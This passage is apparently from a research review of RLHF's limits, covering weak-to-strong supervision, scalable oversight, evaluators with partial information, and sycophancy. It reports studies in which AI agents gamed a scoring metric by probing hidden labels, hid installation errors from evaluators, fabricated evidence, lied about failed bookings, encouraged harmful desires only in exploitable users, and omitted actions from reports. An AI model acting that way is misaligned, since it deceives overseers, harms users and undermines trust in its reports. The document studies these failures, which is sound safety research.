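A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not hurt its performance. The large model can do better than its supervisor because it already learned much of what it needs in pretraining, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to perform.

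When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its weak supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The share rose to nearly 80% when an extra training term encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions even where they contradicted the weak labels. The method worked much less well for predicting the preferences in ChatGPT's reward-modelling data, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

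In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, along with a dataset of chat preferences and two small models (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

That score needs some caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, which let them tune their methods to the test. They also found ways to cheat, such as changing one answer at a time and using the change in score to work out the hidden label. Their best method transferred to new mathematics and coding datasets, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training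 system, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they had not drawn enough information out of the larger model, so a better version might still work.

A high average score can also hide dangerous mistakes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model may become confidently wrong on the examples its supervisor can't judge.

AI systems that do research have since worked on other safety problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they reduced ten specific failures, including deception and sycophancy. But someone has to judge their research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that training AI researchers to satisfy human reviewers will leave mainly the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch. Jacob Pfau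 co-wrote both that paper and the 2023 survey.

### When no judge knows the answer

The experiments had to make the judge weaker than the model while keeping a way to check which answers were correct. The table shows how six of them did it.

| Experiment | What put the judge at a disadvantage | How the researchers knew the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | A well-hidden flaw in a summary | The person who planted the flaw described it |
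| McAleese and colleagues | A subtle bug in code | The contractor who added the bug described it |
| Khan and colleagues | No access to the story | People who had read the story agreed on the answer |
| Burns and colleagues | A much smaller model gave the labels | The datasets contained correct labels |
| Jain and colleagues | Ordinary raters without special training | More reliable human raters had checked the sentences |
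| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | A smaller model acted as judge | The mathematics problems had reference answers |

If a model exceeded every available judge, nobody could fill in the last column. The methods might still work, but it would be much harder to tell. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Both that check and PGR, which the AI agents used to find their best methods, require examples with known answers.

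People judging a superhuman model may also face a different kind of disadvantage. A person who hasn't read a story can understand a quotation from it, but might not understand the decisive step in a superhuman model's argument. Burns and colleagues identify two further differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. Their large models were pretrained on plenty of human-level work, which may have made human-level ability easy to draw out, and superhuman ability may be less accessible. Future models may also be very good at predicting human errors, so a model trained on human labels might learn to reproduce those errors.

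The results might still carry over, because developers could use each generation of models to judge the next, as Kenton and colleagues (2026) point out, so that no judge faces a very large gap in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) models such a chain, in which each model becomes a trusted overseer once a weaker one has checked it. The paper measures gaps in ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games, and it fell further as the systems under oversight became stronger. These figures come from games and may not match real training, but they suggest that dividing a large gap into smaller steps doesn't by itself make oversight reliable.

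### Whether assisted judgment is still RLHF

Whether the survey is right to use the label "fundamental" depends on what counts as RLHF. Under Casper and colleagues' definition, people must judge the outputs and a reward model must learn from their judgments. This still covers annotators who use CriticGPT, and people who judge debates if a reward model learns from their verdicts. Weak-to-strong training can also qualify if the weak supervisor is a person and the strong model becomes the reward model.

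The 2026 debate-training experiment does not qualify, because an AI judge supplied the rewards. The system that Jain and colleagues tested is borderline, because the AI decides about 85% of the sentences by itself.

If assistance allowed people to judge every task reliably, the survey's label would be wrong, because the solution would still be a form of RLHF. Nothing published so far comes close to that. The label is also hard to refute, because whenever AI does most of the judging, a defender of the label can say that the method is no longer RLHF. A more useful test is whether people can confirm an AI's criticism once they see it. People who can are still making the judgment themselves, but if they have to trust the AI, calling the result human feedback would be misleading.

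### What developers are known to use

Companies, universities and independent groups published new experiments on these methods in both 2025 and 2026, but much less is public about how the methods are used in deployed models. OpenAI said in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling. This is good evidence that OpenAI intended to use AI critics, but it doesn't show how widely the company went on to use them or whether they improved ChatGPT.

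Elasky and colleagues report that current training for tasks that software can't check relies substantially on expert human labels, AI ratings or both. Relying on AI ratings bypasses the problem that people judge some tasks poorly. As far as the public record shows, debate and weak-to-strong training are still experimental, although researchers have tried both on models from commercial families. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of AI agents, says it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in production. McAleese and colleagues said the ideal comparison would be between a model trained on AI-assisted human feedback and one trained on unassisted feedback, but no developer appears to have published one.

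## Judging with part of the picture

In the experiments above, debate helped most when judges lacked a text that the debaters had. Missing information, or *partial observability*, is a separate problem from weak judgment. The evaluator does not see everything that determines whether an output is good, so a smarter evaluator with the same information will often reward the same bad outputs.

The survey's example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People compared video clips of its attempts, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. Casper and colleagues cite DeepMind (2020) for this example, but the first-hand account is in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). It reports that the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

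That repair supports the survey's view that the problem is tractable if developers show evaluators everything the policy observes. But the hand was an easy case, because the evaluators lacked only one fact, which a few lines could supply.

### What RLHF learns from appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when developers ignore the problem and run RLHF as usual. They cite the survey, and Anca Dragan co-wrote both papers. Their model has five steps:

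1. The policy produces a sequence of events, which has some true value.
2. The evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The belief gives a probability to each possible sequence.
3. She rates what she saw by averaging the values of those possible sequences. The result is the apparent value.
4. When she compares two logs, she usually prefers the one with the higher apparent value, and she errs more often when the two are close.
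5. The algorithm assumes that she saw everything. With unlimited data it therefore learns the apparent value, and training maximises that.

She may rate some runs too high and others too low. Averaged over a policy's runs,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with a reference policy, it raises both the human evaluator's overestimation and its apparent value. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the evaluator's underestimation but lowers the true value. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole one-hour meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

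Their main theorem compares a truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject with a suboptimal one that it would choose. If the same events always produce the same observations, RLHF's choice must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation because RLHF's choice has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the optimal policy, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

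Suppose success is worth 10 and failure is worth 0. Policy A succeeds 60% of the time and reports its failures, while policy B succeeds 50% of the time and leaves its failures out of its reports. An evaluator who assumes success when no failure is reported will rate A at 6 on average and B at 10. B's true average is 5, but RLHF would choose it because the evaluator overestimates it by 5 points.

General scepticism doesn't help here. If she thought a clean report meant success only half the time, she would mark down A's genuine successes too, and B would still win by 5 to 3. Evidence helps more. If successful runs under both policies came with the output of a passing test, A would win, but only if she thought a clean report without that output had less than a 20% chance of being a success.

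### Too much trust and too little

The theorem allows the evaluator almost any beliefs, even quite unreasonable ones, as long as the probabilities add up to one. But the model assumes a single evaluator with fixed values, who calculates averages over everything that might have happened. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic but expect real evaluators to do no better. The evaluator also doesn't know which policy produced the log. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, her average rating would be correct and the problem would disappear.

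In a software example, the evaluator's judgment depends heavily on how much she trusts the agent. The agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. The driver alone is worth 1 point, both together are worth 11, and a visible failure to install CUDA brings the total to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. Suppose a hidden failure brings the total to −5. A log that confirms only the driver could then mean that the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5.

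The human evaluator will prefer a log that shows no errors to one that shows a failure, unless she is more than 83% sure that the clean log hides a failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and she thinks a clean log is 50% likely to hide a failure. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 4.5 but is actually worth 3. Attempting the installation with errors left visible is worth 3.5, so training with RLHF leads to the worse policy of hiding them.

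If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after installing the driver, which earns 1 point. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that the agent hid a failure will rate that log at −4.4. An attempt that leaves any errors visible averages −2.5, so RLHF would teach the agent to attempt the installation anyway. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious could therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

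These results come from calculations and simulated evaluators. They show that the incentive exists, but not how strong it is in any commercial model.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If developers knew what an evaluator believed, they could interpret her feedback differently. Lang and Forré (2025) return to the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If the evaluator approved because she thought the hand had grasped the ball, her approval is evidence that grasping is good, not that hovering is.

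Lang and colleagues had already tried this correction in four simulated cases. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The corrected version found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

The correction can fail even when the developers know exactly what she believes. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her choices reveal only an average of the values she gives the two cases. A learning system could assign an absurdly high value to success with suppressed errors and still predict every choice she makes. To learn the two values separately, developers would have to show her something different or make further assumptions about her values.

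Real evaluators don't assign a probability to every possible run, so Lang and Forré suggest modelling an evaluator's beliefs about broader features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball or whether a proof is correct. The model doesn't have to match the evaluator exactly, as long as it can represent her beliefs and values. But the examples she sees must be varied enough that, for each kind of fault that matters, some lead her to believe it is present.

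Lang and Forré propose a small change to ordinary RLHF for cases where the evaluator is missing information. During training, the reward model would receive only what the evaluator saw, and developers would then use it to score complete records. Where the evaluator sees everything but misunderstands it, developers would need a model that reproduces the misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they tested none of it.

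Some of the information evaluators lack doesn't exist yet when they give feedback, because an answer's consequences come later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators what happens afterwards. It proves, under a similar model of noisy choice, that showing them a long enough stretch of what follows brings their feedback as close as desired to that of someone who saw every consequence. The survey's remedy would not achieve this, because the policy has not observed those consequences either.

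### When leaving things out helps

Showing evaluators everything is not always the best policy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied an assistant that shares a person's goals but doesn't know exactly what they are. Even this assistant sometimes has reason to withhold information:

- **To pass on what it knows.** A user wants to install CUDA, but only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software. If it can't send a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list.
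- **To learn what the user wants.** The assistant might make two similar options look different, so that the user's choice reveals a preference. This reason disappears if the user can simply tell the assistant.
- **To prevent mistakes.** A user must choose between two settings. The better one is worth 1 or 7 points, with equal probability, and the other is worth nothing. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. In the paper's model people err more when the stakes look small, so they average about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

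The last advantage is tiny and depends on an artificial model of human error. The list of versions is a stronger example. A user who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because the shortened list shows which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person understands the assistant's policy and responds optimally, there is always an optimal arrangement in which that policy as a whole withholds nothing useful. For RLHF, this suggests that developers who shorten a record should tell evaluators how they did it.

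An assistant that shares the user's goals also handles errors differently. In another example, an installation works half the time, and running an experiment afterwards gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the user should not run the experiment. With a log, the user can run it only when the installation worked and gain half a point on average. The assistant therefore does best by turning the log on, whereas an agent trained for approval may do best by hiding the error.

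### Records too long to read

AI agents now take long series of actions, and the software around them can log every step. Evaluators could therefore be given the full information, as the survey recommends, but few could read the whole log. Few experiments have tested how people judge with missing information. In one, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) withheld story passages from human evaluators. The experiments on long agent runs are mostly small.

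*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from three studies with 12 people each. In the first, people supervised a web-browsing agent that displayed its steps, summaries and screenshots. Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

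The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed, though twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. This is worrying because a confident evaluator has less reason to check further.

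Better conditions produce more consistent judgments. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI were given a marking guide, the full list of actions and the screenshots, and pairs of them agreed 89% to 99% of the time on whether an agent had completed its task. This is the best support for the survey's optimism, although people can agree and still be wrong, as two people watching the robot hand probably would have been. Finding the step that went wrong is harder. Trained annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reached an agreement score of only 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

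Most users see much less than these annotators did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. There were about 61 actions per session, and the agent's final report mentioned roughly one in eleven of them. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the session's log.

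A good summary leaves most things out, so these figures don't show that the reports were misleading. That depends on which actions they omitted. About 0.3% of the actions matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders, and omitting one of those could be far worse than omitting fifty file searches. The reports were no less complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader couldn't treat an incomplete report as a warning sign. The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when its actions departed further from that plan.

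Reports like these could affect training. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users rated answers without seeing the web pages behind them, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to train on such feedback. Their theorem assumes that the evaluator's observations depend only on events in the environment, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent writes the report. In those cases, training for approval can change the report's wording without changing the work.

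An AI judge could read the whole log, but AI judges are less accurate on long logs too. On the longest quarter of agent runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests a more modest use of AI, in which a monitor looks for important choices that the agent didn't mention and points the user to the evidence. The user then checks only a few passages, but depends on the monitor to find the right ones.

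Research on checking long agent runs is active, with several new benchmarks in 2026. There is less research on how missing information distorts RLHF, and the main theoretical papers share authors. The survey's optimism is reasonable when developers can easily show the evaluator the missing fact, as they did for the robot hand. With a long agent run, the evaluator may have access to every fact but see only what a person or model has selected for her.

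## Approval won by misleading the evaluator

Judges who lack expertise or information will approve some bad outputs. Casper and colleagues warn that because RLHF rewards approval, it can push a model towards those outputs.

### The incentive to mislead

The argument has four steps:

1. RLHF rewards outputs that the reward model predicts people will approve.
2. People approve some wrong outputs, so approval and quality can differ.
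3. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, whether it makes outputs better or only more convincing.
4. Training will therefore make a model more misleading wherever that is an easier way to win approval than doing the task better.

For a task with right and wrong answers,

approval rate = accuracy × approval of right answers + (1 − accuracy) × approval of wrong answers

Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 55%. If its wrong answers become as convincing as its right ones, the rate rises to 70%. It would also rise to 70% if the model got every answer right, so developers can't tell from the approval rate alone which of these happened.

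Few researchers dispute that models have an incentive to mislead their evaluators, and experiments with AI audiences show models responding to it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. The reward depended almost entirely on how far an AI juror's belief moved towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, training increased the prosecutors' fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six. Some of this was error rather than deceit, since the models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications. Logical arguments also persuaded the juror, but the reward did not favour them over fabrications.

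*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar pattern in simulated sales. Training raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were told to stay truthful. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model based on an AI evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work. During long training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. Using true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

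These experiments don't show that the same outputs would fool people, because a model can exploit a quirk of an AI judge with text that a person would reject. To find out whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people, researchers have to test the trained models on people.

### A trial with human evaluators

The best-known test of this kind comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, who cite the 2023 survey for the difficulty of collecting accurate feedback. They trained models on two tasks:

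- **Reading comprehension.** QuALITY is a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model learned from people's verdicts on such arguments, which came from the debate experiments of Khan and colleagues. Another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots.
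- **Programming.** APPS is a set of coding problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had judged programs by writing two or three simple tests of their own.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the model's answers from before and after training, using 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes and could see the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

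| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. False approval rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives these increases as percentages. In relative terms, people approved wrong answers about 60% more often. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

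Laziness can't explain it either, since the readers used their full three minutes for both versions and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after training. Those programs were harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.1% of the full tests, but an evaluator could see from its clear layout that it missed a condition. The one written after training passed only 32.6%, yet it passed all three tests that an evaluator wrote for it. On the reading task, training made the model better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

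As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy rose, and false approvals increased much less than under the flawed rewards. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### The missing story

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Micah Carroll, who also co-wrote the 2023 survey, argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original paper's training had been too unusual to support its main claim. They report that they had planned to build on the paper and found problems in its code. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly models respond to that incentive under ordinary RLHF. Their critique later appeared in the blog track of the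 ICLR 2026 conference.

Chandna and colleagues object mainly to the reading task. During training, the code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the passage. So the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the models ended up giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

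The human evaluators did have the story, so the flaw affects what the experiment shows about RLHF, but not the finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers.

The original authors replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because real evaluators don't have time to check a long text. They added that the judges in earlier debate experiments could not read the story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, for example, software marked which quotations were genuine.

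The reply is reasonable for the judge, since people do rate answers without reading the sources, but weaker for the policy. A company training a model to answer questions about a document would normally show it the document, and a model that can't find the truth has little to gain from trying. Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, so few readers would have noticed.

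Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Reward and accuracy both rose. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, although the training curves in their appendix show it going from 36% to 70%.

This partial replication covers only one of the three setups and has no human evaluators, so it can't show whether people would have approved more of the remaining wrong answers. It also changed several things at once. Chandna and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these changes by cutting the policy's passages short and hiding the story from the reward model again, while keeping the new model and the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the result didn't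 meet their definition of reward hacking.

That result suggests that the original finding is fragile, but it also means that missing text can't be the whole explanation, contrary to Chandna and colleagues' summary. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original claim, because it requires accuracy to fall. Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same, which would not count as reward hacking under that definition.

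The control run is another problem for the challenge. It probably used the same shortened passages, and if so, a policy with little information became much less misleading when its reward depended on the truth. The reward model's lack of the full story may therefore have mattered more than the policy's.

The programming result is less flawed. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues describe this as less extreme than the reading problem and did not repeat the training. The reward came from two automatic tests, however, so the result concerns training on a stand-in for human judgment.

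The dispute leaves a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. Training against a judge that can't check the facts can produce answers that mislead real people, including people who have a few minutes to look at the evidence. No one yet knows how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, when both the model and the judge are reasonably well informed.

Nobody appears to have repeated the human trial with the full passages. The closest study from 2026, Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), compared open models at different stages of training. It found that citation fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, to 56.7% after it. The increase was not largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, as it should have been if the reward had taught models to fabricate. Models might also invent sources simply because they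 have learned to follow instructions and someone asks for sources. Naboulsi points out that proving the reward is responsible would require an experiment that changes it during training. Researchers are actively studying the incentive, mostly with AI judges, but there is little evidence on whether training with annotator feedback teaches models to mislead people.

### Why users are easier to exploit than annotators

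The evidence is different when feedback comes from a product's users. Thumbs-up ratings cost the company nothing and arrive continuously, but each comes from the person the model is talking to, so the model can learn something about its evaluator before being rated.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might do with that information. Two of the authors, Carroll and Anca Dragan, also co-wrote the survey. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They tried four settings:

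| Setting | What the user wants | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | A ticket, though the booking tool fails | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to do something harmful | To play down the risks |
| Politics | An answer to a political question | To agree with the user, however extreme |

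The model had begun with safety training and mostly behaved well, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In these first experiments, every user's feedback rewarded bad behaviour. In a later therapy experiment, the researchers made only some users exploitable, with background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else proper advice. The result also held when the background details didn't call the users gullible.

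The other 98% of users offer little protection because the model can treat users differently. Most would give it a thumbs-down if it encouraged everyone's harmful desires. By doing so only when it recognises an exploitable user, it gains approval from that group and loses none from the rest. This also makes the problem hard to detect. In the version with 2% exploitable users, scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training.

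Two remedies gave disappointing results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filtered model stopped lying about the ticket but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

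These results show what training can do under the right conditions, but not how common those conditions are. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they admit that the advice setting was unrealistic. They did not test with real users because that would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The targeting result makes realism somewhat less important, because it requires only a small minority of users to behave as the simulation assumes.

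Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. As Williams and colleagues explain, a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators also have less personal interest in the answer. For example, someone rating a stranger's conversation about drugs does not have a craving of their own that the chatbot could endorse. The difference is smaller when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as they did for some of Anthropic's early data, because what they write can reveal who they are.

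Users may find out later whether the advice worked, an advantage annotators rarely have. But most users click before then, and many of their clicks have little to do with quality.

Companies' experience with real users supports the concern, although most published cases are milder than the simulations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions. The version trained hardest on them overused phrases like "bye, sending love!", and the share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and skipped it when the model asked a useful clarifying question. The developers concluded that such signals were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. The best-known failure is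 the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Judging after the consequences

Showing evaluators what happens afterwards, as *RLHS* proposes, could also protect them from misleading answers. The paper, which cites the survey, calls this *hindsight* feedback. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so its authors simulate them:

1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about several products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer can't.
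2. The customer decides whether to buy one.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, for example by revealing whether the television really has the resolution the customer wanted.
4. The customer then rates the chatbot.

The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't improve it by describing a product dishonestly, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

When the customer gave ratings before learning the outcome, training raised satisfaction but made purchases worse. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating from the evaluator, but in a shopping test the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true but misleading statements.

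RLHS then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
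| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

Someone who saw only the first row would have thought the chatbots equally good. The result is encouraging for hindsight feedback, but a language model made the training judgments, and the human participants only tested the finished chatbots. The outcomes were also unusually easy to reveal, because they were simple facts, such as whether a television has the right resolution.

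The shopping experiment also bears on the dispute over the missing story. The chatbot had the right answers but still learned to mislead, because the customer couldn't check them. In the corrected reading task, the reward model had the story and accuracy rose. The comparison suggests that what the judge can check matters most, but the shopping task also differs from the reading task in that an honest answer sometimes disappoints the customer.

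People may not learn from repeated conversations which AI assistants to trust unless they find out which answers were correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they didn't see it, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. The assistants had instructions to argue for a given answer, so the study doesn't show that RLHF makes models misleading.

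Delayed feedback from real people has been tested only on a small scale. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation, then rate it again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 follow-up ratings. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, often because they had checked other sources. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings, and eight people are too few to show how often delayed judgments differ from immediate ones.

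Feedback also has to be delayed long enough for the harm to appear. In the advice setting of Williams and colleagues, simulated users rated the chatbot after acting on its advice, but a harmful choice felt good at first, so users still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. With smoking, for example, evaluators might have to wait decades to see the most important consequence.

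## Where sycophancy comes from

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the person who reads it. Casper and colleagues discuss sycophancy under two headings. They class the first, biased evaluators, as a tractable problem, because the model panders to opinions that better-chosen annotators might not hold. They class the second, evaluators who can be misled, as a fundamental problem, because almost anyone may respond to flattery. They trace sycophancy to the evaluator in both cases, but could not say how much of it RLHF causes. If most of it comes from elsewhere, better feedback alone won't remove it.

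### Three behaviours with one name

Three months after the survey, Sharma, Tong and colleagues published the first large follow-up, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The paper cites the survey, and Tomasz Korbak co-wrote both. The researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for several kinds of sycophancy, which fall into three groups.

| Kind | Test | Result |
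|---|---|---|
| Deferring to a claim in the prompt | The user asks a question and tentatively suggests a wrong answer | Accuracy fell by up to 27% |
| Giving way when challenged | The user replies to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | The worst model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Praising or validating the user | The user asks for comments on an argument, poem or solution and says they like it | Comments became more positive, though the text was the same |

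The user may be right, and a model that never reconsidered an answer would be just as unreliable as a sycophantic one. Testing fairly for sycophancy therefore requires knowing whether the user was right, which is easy to determine for a quiz question and much harder for a judgment about a poem.

### What annotators reward

Sharma and colleagues tested whether annotators prefer agreement, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the annotators' choices when the others stayed the same.

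Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer annotators preferred, but no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning.

Training on such preferences had mixed effects. Claude 2 gave more biased praise and repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. But when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, users' mistakes and wrong suggestions had less influence on the chosen answers. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

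In another test, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers hadn't stated the misconception themselves and couldn't look anything up, so they seem to have been misled more than biased. The test is close to a worst case because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

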